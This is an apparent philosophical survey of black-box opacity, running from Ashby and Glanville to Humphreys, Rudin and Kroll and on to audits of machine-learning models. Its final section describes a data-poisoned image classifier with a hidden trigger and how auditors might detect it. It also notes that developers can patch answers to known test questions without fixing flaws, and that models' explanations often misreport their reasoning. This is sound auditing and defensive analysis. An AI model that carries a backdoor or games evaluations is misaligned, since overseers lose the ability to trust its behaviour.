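The best-known small example is Ashby's own device, the Ashby Box. Cretu (2019), in *Learning the Ashby Box*, reports that cyberneticians have described it as the prototype of a black box. He infers from Ashby's journal that it may have been meant to represent the environment in which an artificial brain would operate. Cretu designed an artificial observer for boxes of this type and found that the observer must itself be non-trivial to gain and keep control of one. It has to use the results of its own actions to build, take apart and rebuild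 the function by which it acts. This result concerns control, which is different from knowing what is inside, just as a driver can control a car without being able to draw its gearbox. Cretu also derived the observer's design from assumptions implicit in the box, so the observer did not start from nothing.

Moore's results show when an experiment can identify a non-trivial machine, though people sometimes treat such machines as beyond analysis. If the experimenter knows no upper limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can identify the machine, just as eight lines could not rule out a lamp box that reverses after its hundredth step. If the experimenter knows an upper limit, and every state can lead to every other, one sufficiently long experiment will identify the machine, apart from the names of its states and any duplicate states. That experiment may take far longer than anyone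 can wait, but this is a different obstacle from having no experiment that would work.

### Relative, but not a matter of opinion

What the watcher can learn about the humming machine depends on the watcher's access to it, not on what the watcher believes or how clever the watcher is. Anyone who arrives while the machine is running and has only the lamp to go by cannot tell *a* from *c*.

Two observers with different access to a machine may make statements that sound contradictory and both be right. Ashby described a machine with five states in which *h* and *k* alternate, *l* and *j* alternate, and *m* leads to *l*. Someone who can tell all five apart will say it always ends up in a cycle. Someone who can distinguish only *m* from the rest will see it leave *m* and then stay put, and will say it has no cycle. In his similar example from English brewing, an exciseman who knows every brewery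 in his district will say the industry is localised, while a map-maker who cannot mark any one county as its seat will say it is not. The contradiction disappears once each statement specifies which distinctions it takes into account, and both are then true for everybody.

Observers can also be wrong about which of their own actions are inputs. In Pavlov's experiment, a dog that has often heard a bell with its food learns to salivate at the bell alone. Von Foerster recounts a variation in which a Polish psychologist removed the clapper without telling the assistant. The assistant stepped forward and rang the silent bell, and the dog salivated anyway. Von Foerster remarks that the sound had been a stimulus for Pavlov but not for the dog.

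Ashby thought that the immediate concern of science is to co-ordinate what various observers discover, each of which is only part of the truth, rather than to establish what a system "really" is. This is possible because the discoveries are related in definite ways. Anyone with the four-state table can derive the records of both the lamp and the hum from it and explain why the listener's first rule failed, but nobody can derive the hum's record from the lamp's. Some descriptions are therefore better than others, and a defender of the non-relational view could argue from this that the most detailed one describes the machine itself.

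"Most detailed" covers only the states that someone has thought of distinguishing. Ashby remarks that any real object can affect its surroundings in indefinitely many ways, so a thermometer on the casing might divide *a* into a warm *a* and a cold *a*. But if the temperature has no effect on how the machine moves, the listener can still learn the order of the original four states from the hum, while the watcher still cannot learn it from the lamp.

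## If every object is a black box, does the concept say anything?

The humming machine had a casing, but a machine without one can also contain things that nobody notices. Ashby's example is a bicycle. He wrote that people tend to think a bicycle is not a black box because they can see every link between the pedals and the wheel. But the ultimate links are the forces between atoms that hold the metal together, and a rider doesn't see those. A child can learn to ride knowing only that pressing the pedals makes the wheels go round.

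Ashby concluded that real objects "are in fact all Black Boxes". He considered black box theory to be simply the theory of real objects, with close attention to what information an observer gets from an object and how.

One objection is that a term that applies to everything can't distinguish one thing from another. If a customs officer labels every suitcase "suspicious", the label doesn't help anyone decide which to search. Likewise, if the bicycle and the sealed bomb-sight are both black boxes, the term doesn't indicate whether someone can see how an object works.

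Ashby's bicycle example also supports less than he concluded from it. It shows that someone who looks at a bicycle with the naked eye misses something, but physicists have instruments for studying the forces between atoms. To conclude that every object is a black box, Ashby needed the premise that whatever instruments people use, they will know some part of the object only by how it responds. That premise is plausible, since a physicist who studies an electron also records what it does under given conditions, but Ashby did not argue for it there.

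### Complete knowledge and particular questions

The best reply to the objection is that every object is a black box only in the sense that nobody knows it completely, and people usually want to know something in particular. Suppose a bicycle has forty teeth on the cog at its pedals and twenty on the one at its rear wheel. By counting them, a rider can work out that the wheel turns twice for each turn of the pedals, and knowing about atoms would not improve the answer. But to predict whether the frame will crack next winter, the rider needs to know about the metal, and looking at the chain will not help. The same bicycle is transparent for the first question and opaque for the second. So even if nobody knows any object completely, an object is opaque only to someone who lacks the knowledge their purpose requires, and the word "opaque" still distinguishes some cases from others.

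Ashby gave scientists similar advice. A beginner studying a cluster of 20,000 stars will say he wants to know what the cluster will do, which means the path of every star. If he got his wish, he would have many volumes of numerical tables and would realise that he had not wanted them. He usually wants to know something simple, such as whether the cluster will contract to a ball or spread out into a disc. Mathematicians have methods that can answer such questions without calculating the paths.

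A concept can also apply to everything and still have consequences, as the concept of mass does in physics. One consequence of Ashby's theory is that an observer who has the complete table for each of several boxes, and knows how they are connected, can predict what the whole assembly will do without opening any of them. The lamp box, for example, moves forward through red, green and blue with its switch up, and backward with its switch down. If someone adds a light sensor that holds the switch up while the lamp is red and down otherwise, red will be followed by green, green by red, and blue by green. The assembly will alternate between red and green, and blue can appear only at the start.

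Ashby used this result against loose talk of "emergent" properties, which supposedly belong to a whole and cannot be predicted from its parts. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, yet mixing them produces a solid. He argued that anyone surprised by this knew only that each substance was a gas, which is far less than a black box's table would contain. "Complete" here means complete for a chosen set of inputs and outputs, and observers can often obtain such knowledge. The claim that every object is a black box concerns completeness without that restriction, so a box can be black in Ashby's sense even when an observer knows its whole table.

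### Blackness as a way of theorising

Ashby's claim leaves room for disagreement about what makes an object a black box. Bunge's *A General Black Box Theory* (1963) presents a mathematical theory in which a channel for each kind of stimulus and response connects the box with its surroundings, and a general formula relates the response to the input. His worked examples are a box that transmits a signal perfectly, one that damps it and one that amplifies it. The theory applies to physical, biological and social systems because it leaves out the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli and responses. Bunge called it superficial for the same reason. He built it to show what one can and cannot achieve with a phenomenological approach, which describes how something behaves without explaining why.

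"Superficial" describes the theory, and the system may have any amount of structure. If "black" likewise describes the approach, then Ashby's claim that every object is a black box means only that people can study any object by its inputs and outputs, which is true and fairly modest.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Basic Concepts of the Systems Approach* applies the same idea to a city. To estimate how much carbon dioxide a city produces, it is enough to know how much fuel enters it. One could trace the fuel to each building, but the estimate does not depend on which chimney produced which smoke. The "black" and "white" views describe the same city, and people choose between them according to what they want to calculate.

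### The box as the observer's invention

Glanville (2003), in *Behaving Well*, gives the observer a much larger role, calling the black box a "phantasm" that an observer inserts to account for a change. Suppose a householder notices that the hall lamp dims now and then, and guesses that something in the wiring dims it when anyone switches on the kettle. "Something in the wiring" is her black box. By inserting it, she divides what she saw into an input, the kettle, and an output, the lamp. She can then switch on the toaster to test her explanation, and revise it if the lamp does something unexpected.

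Cyberneticians call this "whitening" the box. For Glanville, an observer who whitens a box only produces a viable explanation, one that keeps fitting the observations, and never opens the box. *Darkening the Black Box* makes viability, rather than truth, the test of an explanation. An earlier paper, *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (Glanville, 1982), already connects blackness with an observer who does not know what is going on inside, and whiteness with one who *believes* that he knows.

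Glanville's texts differ on whether the box contains anything. In 2003 he wrote that observers remain ignorant of what, if anything, goes on inside. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, quotes stronger statements, one from 1997 that "there is nothing there" and one from 2009 that the box has no inside. Nizami also notes that Glanville nevertheless said the box had a mechanism. Being unable to look inside would justify the 2003 statement, but not the claim that nothing is there.

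This constructivist reading is most persuasive about other people. Glanville (1997), in *Behind the Curtain*, asks how people can communicate when none of them can know another's understanding. You can ask a friend what she meant, and ask again if her answer puzzles you, but you can never compare her understanding directly with your own.

### Boxes within boxes

In Glanville's account, an observer and a box can each count as a black box for the other, because each one's output is the other's input. Together they also form a new black box for anyone who studies the pair from outside, and so on without end.

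To illustrate the argument, suppose an engineer is testing a device in a locked room. Her supervisor pushes instructions under the door and gets written reports back. If she never reports a difference between red and green, the device's lamp may have only one colour, or she may be colour-blind. The supervisor cannot tell which from the reports, because they depend on both the engineer and the device. But this is a limit on what he can learn from outside the room, and if he has a key, he can go in and look at the lamp.

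Nizami criticizes Glanville for never settling whether an outer observer can reach the inner box directly. In the 1982 paper, the outer observer's inputs go straight to the inner box, as if the first observer were not there. In the later papers, they stop at the boundary around the box and its first observer. Glanville gave no reason for the change, so Nizami supplied one, using the distinction between trivial machines and non-trivial ones, whose internal state changes. If the inner box and its observer are trivial, neither changes the other, and an outer observer can ignore the first observer and probe the box directly. If they are non-trivial, each changes the other, and no outer observer can separate what belongs to the box from what belongs to its observer.

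This explains the two drawings but probably overstates what a changing state prevents. A lamp that lights at every third press is a non-trivial machine. If the engineer presses the button once and leaves, the lamp lights at her supervisor's second press, one press earlier than he would expect from a fresh count. After that he knows the count exactly, and her press no longer matters. In other machines an early press destroys evidence for good. Whether that happens depends on the machine's table, and not just on whether it has internal states.

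Nizami then argues that a non-trivial machine can consist of trivial ones. He reproduces an example of von Foerster's in which someone types letters and the machine outputs digits. For the word USA it outputs 111 or 000, depending on which of two internal states it starts in. Two fixed tables specify the machine. One gives the output for each combination of letter and state, and the other gives the next state. Each table is a trivial machine because it always gives the same result for the same entry. Nizami infers that white boxes may lie at the core of every black box, which brings him closer to the view that there is something inside for people to know.

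*Mind and Machine*, his companion paper, concludes that non-trivial machines are the only true black boxes. This is another answer to the triviality objection, because some objects would then not be black boxes. But the resulting classification is odd. A sealed resistor would not be a black box even if nobody could open it, while a drinks machine with a glass front would be one because it keeps count of coins.

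### A mechanism that people know to different degrees

A realist holds that a mechanism exists whether or not anyone has found it, and that observers differ in how much they know about it. Much of Ashby's chapter reads naturally this way. He wrote about doctors and psychologists trying to deduce something about a mechanism they could not observe, which assumes the mechanism exists.

Ashby's example of rubber shows where a realist and a constructivist disagree. A stretched rubber band contracts when released, and Ashby reports that chemists spent years looking for what made the rubber molecule contract. They eventually discovered that a single stretched molecule does not contract. In a piece of rubber, the molecules jostle one another, which keeps most of them shorter than their full length, just as people on a crowded beach would soon push the ends of a straight rope closer together. A constructivist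 can say that the old explanation stopped being viable once chemists had more observations to fit. A realist will agree, and add that the molecules were already jostling when chemists still accepted that explanation.

### An engineer opens a sealed unit

An engineer has a sealed unit whose output is always half the voltage she puts in. She opens it and finds two equal resistors in series, with the output taken from the point between them, a circuit she has used many times. She predicts that if she puts in 10 volts and cuts the resistor between the output and the return wire, a voltmeter on the output will show the full 10 volts. She does so, and the voltmeter shows 10.

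In Bunge's view, the unit was a black box as long as she described it only by the halving rule. The rule was and remains correct for the uncut unit. She has moved to a theory that includes structure, and the unit did not have to change for her to do so. This reading leaves out whether she had a choice, which is important for a question about opacity. Someone who is not allowed to break the seal may write down the same rule because it is the only theory available to them.

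According to the realist, the resistors were there before she broke the seal, and she has now discovered them. She still does not know how electrons move through their material, so her knowledge has grown but is still incomplete. The realist needs to specify what this growth is relative to, because a chemist who analysed the casing would also learn more about the unit but would be no better at predicting the effect of the cut.

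Suppose someone opens a sealed unit and finds resistors inside. Glanville could answer in two ways. He could say that a black box by definition cannot be opened, so the unit was never one. The claim that nobody can open a black box then can't be refuted, but we learn nothing from it about sealed units. Or he could say that the unit is still black, because she has only used new observations to build a more detailed explanation, and each resistor is now a black box. Ashby could accept most of this second answer, since he thought that an observer who adds inputs and outputs has, in effect, a new box.

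But Ashby's argument does not support Glanville's further claim that the observer "remains entirely ignorant" of what is in the box. A protocol may reveal something about what is inside an object even if no protocol reveals everything about it. Before opening the unit, the engineer could not tell which of many circuits was producing the halving. Afterwards she could rule out most of them and predict what a cut would do. A constructivist can describe this as a gain in viability, but still needs another argument for calling her just as ignorant as before.

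Ashby's best evidence for the limits of observation assumes that boxes have contents. No test can distinguish his covered wheel from the matching covered circuit, yet he called the two machines "utterly dissimilar" in other respects. If there were nothing under the covers, there would be no difference for the observer to miss. A constructivist can still treat the wheel and the circuit as further constructions, so the example doesn't prove realism, but it doesn't support constructivism either.

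### Not opened, impossible to open, no need to open

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for boxes that are closed for different reasons. The bomb-sight is a box that someone has not opened but could with the right tools. Ashby also mentions a new type of enemy mine that explodes when people investigate it. The investigators may be unable to open it and survive, but its makers know what is inside, so even "cannot be opened" usually means "cannot be opened by these people with these tools". Glanville's black box is closed to everybody, but only because he defined it that way.

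A planner who wants to know only the city's total carbon dioxide emissions doesn't need to open the box. If she has to decide which chimneys should get filters, she must find out which ones smoke. A box can also be impossible to open and not worth opening. Soldiers who only have to keep people away from the mine don't need to understand its fuse, but those who have to disarm it do. The mine is therefore opaque only to the second group, although neither group can open it.

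None of this helps the maker of the tangled circuit, whose box is already open.

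## Opacity relative to an agent: Humphreys and after

The maker of the tangled circuit can see every wire but still cannot say how the circuit counts to three. Scientists who simulate the weather on a computer are often in a similar position. They have the equations and the program, and they can print any number the program calculates along the way. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called their difficulty epistemic opacity ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). In a 2004 book, quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, he wrote that many simulations are opaque because most of their steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification". He did not say in that sentence who might be trying to inspect them, but five years later he added an observer.

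### Two definitions

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of the process. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X could not know all of them, "given the nature of X".

Humphreys defines opacity relative to some X, so a process may be opaque to one person but not to another who knows its steps. X need not be a person. Humphreys thought that in many sciences there are now better authorities than humans, and he wanted a theory of knowledge that covers them too. The definition also specifies a time t, because people learn. A program may be opaque to a new employee on Monday but not on Friday, after she has read the documentation. The definition of essential opacity has no t, presumably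 because learning does not change an agent's nature.

Humphreys illustrated "epistemically relevant" with a mathematical proof. One reader counts a certain step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it so trivial that the proof could do without it. He added only that relevance depends on the kind of process. The definition needs some such restriction because it requires the agent to know "all" the relevant elements, so not knowing one is enough for opacity. Without a restriction, Ashby's bicycle would be opaque to almost every rider, because few know the forces between its atoms.

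*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) favours a later version by the philosophers Durán and Formanek, which ties relevance to justification. In their version, a process is opaque to X if X does not have access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of the justification. A program that issues storm warnings is then opaque to a forecaster who cannot check the grounds for a warning, but not to a programmer who can check them, even if the programmer cannot work out why the program runs so slowly.

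Humphreys had practical impossibility in mind. If a computer performs a billion steps in a second, a person checking one step per second without a break would need almost 32 years to check them all. Checking a day-long simulation would take about 2.7 million years of such work, so a team would not help much. He called it a "philosophical fantasy" to argue from a future computer that calculates every state instantly.

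But a practical impossibility can end. Suppose a computer adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, one at a time. A clerk checking the total has to go through 999 additions, unless they know that it is half of 1,000 × 1,001, which gives 500,500 in one line. Similarly, Humphreys wrote that if mathematicians found exact solutions to simulation equations that people can now solve only step by step on a computer, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. Human nature would not have changed, so either that opacity was never essential, or "the nature of X" includes the mathematics and machines that X has at the time.

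Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reads the phrase in the second way. He holds that opacity is essential as long as the agent has no realistic way past a given set of real-world limits. *Solving the Black Box Problem* likewise counts time, money and computing power among the limits that Humphreys meant. On this reading, essential opacity need not be permanent, despite its name, because a new technique can turn it into ordinary opacity.

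### Ashby's observers and Humphreys's agents

A deaf watcher in the same room as the humming machine would record the same protocol as the watcher who could not hear it through thick glass, so under Ashby's theory both have the same limits. In Humphreys's terms they differ. If the hum matters, the machine is opaque to both, but only the deaf watcher's ignorance comes from the watcher's own nature, because the hearing watcher could walk round the glass. Even this would change if someone gave the deaf watcher a microphone that showed the hum with a needle on a dial.

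Ashby's observers differ mainly in their terminals and in which states they can tell apart, whereas Humphreys's agents differ in what they know and how much they can take in. By Humphreys's definition, a circuit can therefore be opaque to its maker even when none of it is hidden from them. Ashby knew that a very large system may overwhelm its observer, but he did not include this in his account of the black box.

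Humphreys's definition also has a gap, because it doesn't include inputs, outputs or a protocol. By his definition, the listener in the next room was ignorant of the machine's state after one reading, but only a table like Ashby's shows that a second reading would reveal it.

Someone who follows every step may also gain the wrong kind of knowledge. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a "mountain of computer tape". Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Ashby's beginner with the star cluster would have the same problem. If the relevant elements are things like turbulence, an observer could memorise the whole tape without knowing them.

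### Six people and one loan program

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik concludes that a computing system is "never opaque in and of itself", but only with respect to some agent. Humphreys had largely left open what counts as "relevant", and Zednik specifies it by asking what people need to know for their role. His example, from Tomsett and colleagues (2018), is a program that a bank has trained on the records of earlier borrowers to estimate the risk of lending to a new applicant.

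| Role | Who it is | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | the teller who types in the application | that the date of birth starts with the year |
| Executor | the employee who decides on the loan | that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | the applicant | which factors led to the decision |
| Data-subject | an earlier borrower | which of their personal data the bank used for training |
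| Creator | the software engineer | which internal variables connect the inputs with the output |
| Examiner | a regulator or lawyer | whether the program links a foreign birthplace with high risk |

A printout of internal variables that satisfies the engineer is useless to the applicant, who wants to know whether a low income led to the refusal. Zednik sorts such needs using the vision researcher David Marr's distinction between asking what a system does, why it does it, how, and where. The teller asks what the program does and the engineer asks how. Most of the others ask why, and answering them often requires looking at the world outside the machine. Zednik retells a story, probably untrue, about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks showed sunny weather and all those of enemy tanks showed clouds, so the network had learned to recognise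 the weather instead. An investigator could discover this without knowing any of the network's weights, by giving it pictures of cloudy fields without tanks.

The teller's row is the least convincing. A teller who has not read the manual lacks relevant knowledge, so Humphreys's wider definition covers the case, but few people would call a program a black box because of a date format. Defenders of the non-relational view can fairly complain that such cases make opacity look more relational than it is. They are interested in the engineer, who has read the manual and every line of the program and still does not know which variables matter.

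### Opaque in its steps, or opaque in what it is about

Greif separates two questions that writers often confuse. One is whether opacity is a property of a system or the situation of an agent dealing with it. The other is whether people fail to understand a computation itself or how it relates to what it models.

He largely follows Humphreys on the system and the agent, but he finds relativity at two levels. Individuals differ in their knowledge and interests, so an accountant will understand a tax program better than a plumber does. Whole populations, such as human beings, also share limits on the amount and complexity of the information they can process, and neither the accountant nor the plumber can follow a billion steps. Some philosophers, including Beisbart (2021), define opacity by how difficult it is for *humans* to know and understand why a process has the results it has. This definition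 fixes the population, which makes it easy to overlook that opacity is still relative to one.

Greif's account of how a computation relates to its subject starts from a remark in Alan Turing's 1946 letter to Ashby. Turing wrote that a digital computer can in theory model any other machine if it has suitable instructions. The same elementary operations can therefore make up a model of the weather or of a bank's customers. Greif compares them to the letters of an alphabet, which have no meaning individually, whereas a single brush stroke in a painting may stand for an object. An observer could understand each operation in a program without knowing what the program is about.

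This observer needs to be told how people interpret the output, and a better memory would not help. The difficulty comes from a feature of computers and affects every human who uses them, but the remedy, if there is one, is information about something outside the computer. This kind of opacity is therefore hard to assign to the system or to the agent alone.

### Access, link and semantic opacity

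A hospital might have a program that predicts from a patient's genes whether they will fall ill. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, distinguish three things people could fail to understand about such a program.

Under *access opacity*, someone cannot find out where a relevant part of the system is and what it does there. The part may belong to the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. The causes are much the same as the three Burrell lists. How much detail someone needs depends on their task. A biologist who uses the program to predict cancer may be content with a description of its functions, while a computer scientist who checks its reliability may want to know about the algorithm, the code and even the hardware.

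*Link opacity* concerns the illness. Doctors may know the program's whole formula but not whether a gene causes the illness or merely tends to occur with the real cause. They then cannot tell whether a drug that blocks the gene would help. Facchini and Termine divide link opacity by whether people lack knowledge of causes, mechanisms or laws.

*Semantic opacity* is the inability to give a meaning to what the program has stored or to the inferences it makes. A doctor can understand a rule that refers every patient with a certain mutation to a specialist, but she can't give a meaning to a stored value of 0.031.

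None of the three is necessary or sufficient for another. If the hospital replaced its program with a short list of readable rules, the doctors would have no trouble with access or meaning, but they might still not know the cause. Facchini and Termine expect a molecular biologist who studies how mutations lead to disease to find a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions) as opaque as a deep network, because neither contains the mechanism.

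Facchini and Termine, citing Cichy and Kaiser (2019), also report that researchers who build computer models of human vision consider deep networks more transparent than systems of written rules. Computer scientists generally hold the opposite view. Both kinds of model can simulate high-level processes of vision, but networks also explain how something that works in a similar way to a brain, without written rules, could carry those processes out.

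This report may be accurate, but how much it proves is open to doubt. The vision researchers want to understand brains, so they are asking a different question from the computer scientists, and each question could have one correct ranking. Their reason also holds only if networks resemble brains in the right respects. Greif describes deep networks as intentionally unlike biological ones, in contrast to a related family of models designed to be biologically realistic. If he is right, a vision researcher who finds an ordinary deep network transparent in this sense may be mistaken. The example does show that a ranking of model types is incomplete without a stated purpose for the models.

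Facchini and Termine still partly keep the usual ranking, which puts rules above networks whoever is reading them. In their account of semantic opacity, the rules of a rule-based system can easily be given a clear meaning, while the numbers in a deep network have no standard meaning beyond making the prediction error small.

### Ranking models by type

Facchini and Termine call the usual ranking the received view. It treats opacity as an intrinsic property that some systems have because they are complex and do not work with symbols. In a survey they quote, Guidotti and colleagues (2018) recognise a small set of interpretable models, namely decision trees, rules and linear models. Facchini and Termine suggest that the view is common because most researchers in the field are computer scientists, who want to understand how a system works inside and whether it is reliable. Both tasks are easier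 with simple symbolic models.

Recent papers still look for a source of opacity in the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) ties opacity to both systems and users, but expects that learning systems will often be opaque even in principle. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that designers with full access to a network's training may not understand how it learns, and suggests that "more intrinsic properties" of the training method may be responsible. The designers' access rules out secrecy as the cause, but their own limits could still be part of the cause.

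The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of building a black box and then a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the black box in the other 10 per cent, and users cannot tell which cases those are. For decisions such as parole, she wants developers to start with models that people can interpret.

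Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. An algorithm called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. The rules are also easier to use correctly. If a clerk mistypes one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

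COMPAS is a poor example of a model that is opaque because of its type. Experts designed it, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. She therefore distinguishes proprietary black boxes from those that are "too complicated for any human to comprehend", and puts deep networks in the second group.

Rudin's phrase "for any human" refers to an observer, as does much else in her account. She writes that interpretability depends on the domain, that it has no all-purpose definition, and that an interpretable model is usually one that is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. She also doesn't think a model is interpretable just because it is of the right type, since some methods produce 200 logical conditions where five would have been as accurate. Her proposal requires only that developers can tell in advance which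 models the people concerned will be able to follow, so opacity can still be relative to an observer.

### When every observer agrees

The strongest argument for the non-relational view is that the ranking hardly ever depends on who does the ranking. Suppose a judge, a defendant, a statistician and a software engineer each receive the three rules and a printout of a network with a million weights. All four can apply the rules in their heads and say what would have changed a prediction, but none of them can do this with the printout. Almost any other four people would produce the same order. When a measurement comes out the same no matter who takes it, people normally conclude that it measures something about the object.

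The reply is that the four may agree because they are so alike. To explain why short models are easier to interpret, Rudin cites a finding about human memory, that people can handle at most about seven things at once, give or take two. Similarly, a marsh marigold looks plain yellow to nearly everyone because people have the same kind of eyes, but a bee, whose eyes respond to ultraviolet light, sees a dark centre.

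The reply shows that agreement among humans is not proof, but it does not identify an observer who would reverse the order by finding the network easier to understand than the rules. A being with an enormous memory might find both equally easy. Then the order would never be reversed, even though the network was not opaque to that being. Both sides agree that the network would still be larger and more tangled than the rules. A defender of non-relational opacity would have to explain why the network should still count as opaque when that being understands it completely.

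### Who has to act

Even if opacity depends partly on the observer, it does not follow that the observer should study harder. The steps in front of a town hall are an obstacle only for people who cannot climb them, but the council may still have a duty to build a ramp.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, worries that the makers of computer systems escape such duties when people call the systems inscrutable. Treating a system's effects as unforeseeable, he writes, "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Someone judged the system fit for its purpose, and others can ask for that person's reasons, including which alternatives the designers rejected and how they tested the result. Kroll accepts that a system may be opaque to certain observers, but he attributes this to power, because those who control a system have information that those affected by it lack. He admits that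 learned systems are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism, but using one without adequate checks is still a choice, and he would call it malpractice. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, and the law still holds them to a standard of care.

Kroll is right that a bank cannot plead ignorance about its own decision to use a loan program. But the bank may trust the program because it has produced good results for years, and still not know why the program refused a particular applicant. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, mentions a similar case from physics. Physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, even though some were inscrutable in practice. People can therefore have good reasons to use an opaque system. Kroll's argument shows that makers are responsible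 for opaque systems, but it doesn't show that no system is opaque.

He also thinks that outsiders can learn much from inputs, outputs and results. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. ProPublica also used race in a simple model of the scores and, according to Rudin, wrongly concluded that COMPAS used race too. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a program that uses only those two could produce similar scores. In Ashby's terms, ProPublica could calculate the error rates from the protocol, but more than one mechanism fitted the protocol.

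These writers differ on who should deal with opacity and how. Zednik thinks whoever explains a system must first find out which question each person is asking. If Humphreys is right that some processes are essentially opaque to humans, teaching people about them will not be enough, and someone has to provide better tools or replace the processes. Kroll wants designers to record their requirements and tests so that others can review them. He also wants a theory of software malpractice for when designers fall short. He concedes that hardly anyone has worked out what would count as sufficiently responsible behaviour.

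Rudin also puts the burden on the makers. She considers a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well, and a weaker one that would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter proposal of hers, under which deployers must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. If nobody has yet looked for an interpretable model, the first rule lets a company use its black box but holds it responsible if someone later finds one that performs equally well. The stricter rule bars the company from using the black box until it has shown that no such model exists.

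## Deep networks: every part readable, the workings still obscure

A regulator enforcing either of Rudin's rules would need someone to examine the company's black box, and what that examiner could learn would depend on which parts they could access. Ashby's concept suits this situation because it describes each examiner by the inputs they can set and the outputs they can record.

### Four observers of one network

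Suppose a company sells animal shelters a network that labels photographs "cat" or "dog". A prankster had tampered with the training data, adding pictures of cats with a small yellow square in the corner and labelling them "dog". The network is accurate on ordinary photographs, but a yellow square makes it call any cat a dog. Computer scientists call such a hidden trigger a backdoor.

A user at one of the shelters sends photographs over the internet and gets labels back. After 10,000 photographs, the user knows how often the network mislabeled them but has no reason to suspect a backdoor unless one had a yellow square in the corner.

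An auditor has the weights and may run the network and print every activation, but may not change anything. From the weights, the auditor can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would alter the score for "dog", which makes it easier to search for photographs that the network gets wrong. Suppose the search leads to the yellow square. By comparing photographs with and without it, the auditor finds a unit that is active only when the square is there.

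That unit might respond to the square without affecting the label. A researcher who can also alter activations sets the unit to zero and runs the same photographs again. If the network now labels the cats correctly, the unit helps cause the mistake. In Ashby's terms, the researcher has an input that the auditor lacks. This difference is partly a matter of permission, since anyone with the weights and a computer could make the same change.

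A developer has the training data and the logs, which include weights saved at various points during training. The developer can look for the doctored pictures and find out who supplied them. The finished network may not contain this information, because two different training histories can end with the same weights. Likewise, once the lamp on the machine with two buttons was lit, only someone who had looked inside earlier could know whether the machine had started in *p* or *r*.

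| Observer | Protocol | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | photographs and labels | How often was the network wrong about these photographs? | Will it fail on a kind of photograph that nobody has sent? |
| Auditor | also the weights, and the activations for each photograph | Which units respond to the square? | Who put the square in the training data? |
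| Researcher | also the labels after a change to an activation | Does switching off this unit correct the label? | Why did training produce this unit? |
| Developer | also the training data and the saved weights | Which training pictures contain the square? | What do the millions of other weights do? |

The developer has the longest protocol but could still be the last to learn about the square if nobody at the company thought to look for it.

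### What outside evaluators get to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call the user's position black-box access. What they call white-box access covers both the auditor's and the researcher's positions, and includes permission to train the network further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing some activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and internal test results. As of January 2024, they found no widely adopted norms for AI audits. As far as was publicly known, developers of the most advanced proprietary systems had given outside auditors only black-box access and limited documentation.

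They argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit, mainly because there are too many possible inputs to test. Even a picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms. At a billion pictures a second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs are worth trying, and their results depend on those guesses. Queries can reveal a fault, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can guarantee that there is none, and the eight lines about the lamp box had the same limitation.

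An auditor who can only query a system also cannot tell which part of it produced a response. A company may put a filter in front of its network, for example, and a refusal could come from either one. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answer does not help much either. Casper and colleagues report that such explanations tend not to match how the model arrived at the answer.

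Their example of what activations add is a test for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to its user's opinions. An auditor wants to know whether a model will treat conservatives and liberals differently. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With access to the activations, the auditor can also train a small program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, though a better program might have succeeded. If it succeeds, the model may still not use the information, and the auditor has to alter the activations to find out.

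*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every audit needs, because it provides evidence about the particular system being audited. Auditors can easily repeat queries, and according to the paper, the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee covers only the inputs they tried, and it fails if a company treats auditors' queries differently from everyone else's. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. An auditor who read the shelter network's weights but never ran it would know less about its mistakes than the user does.

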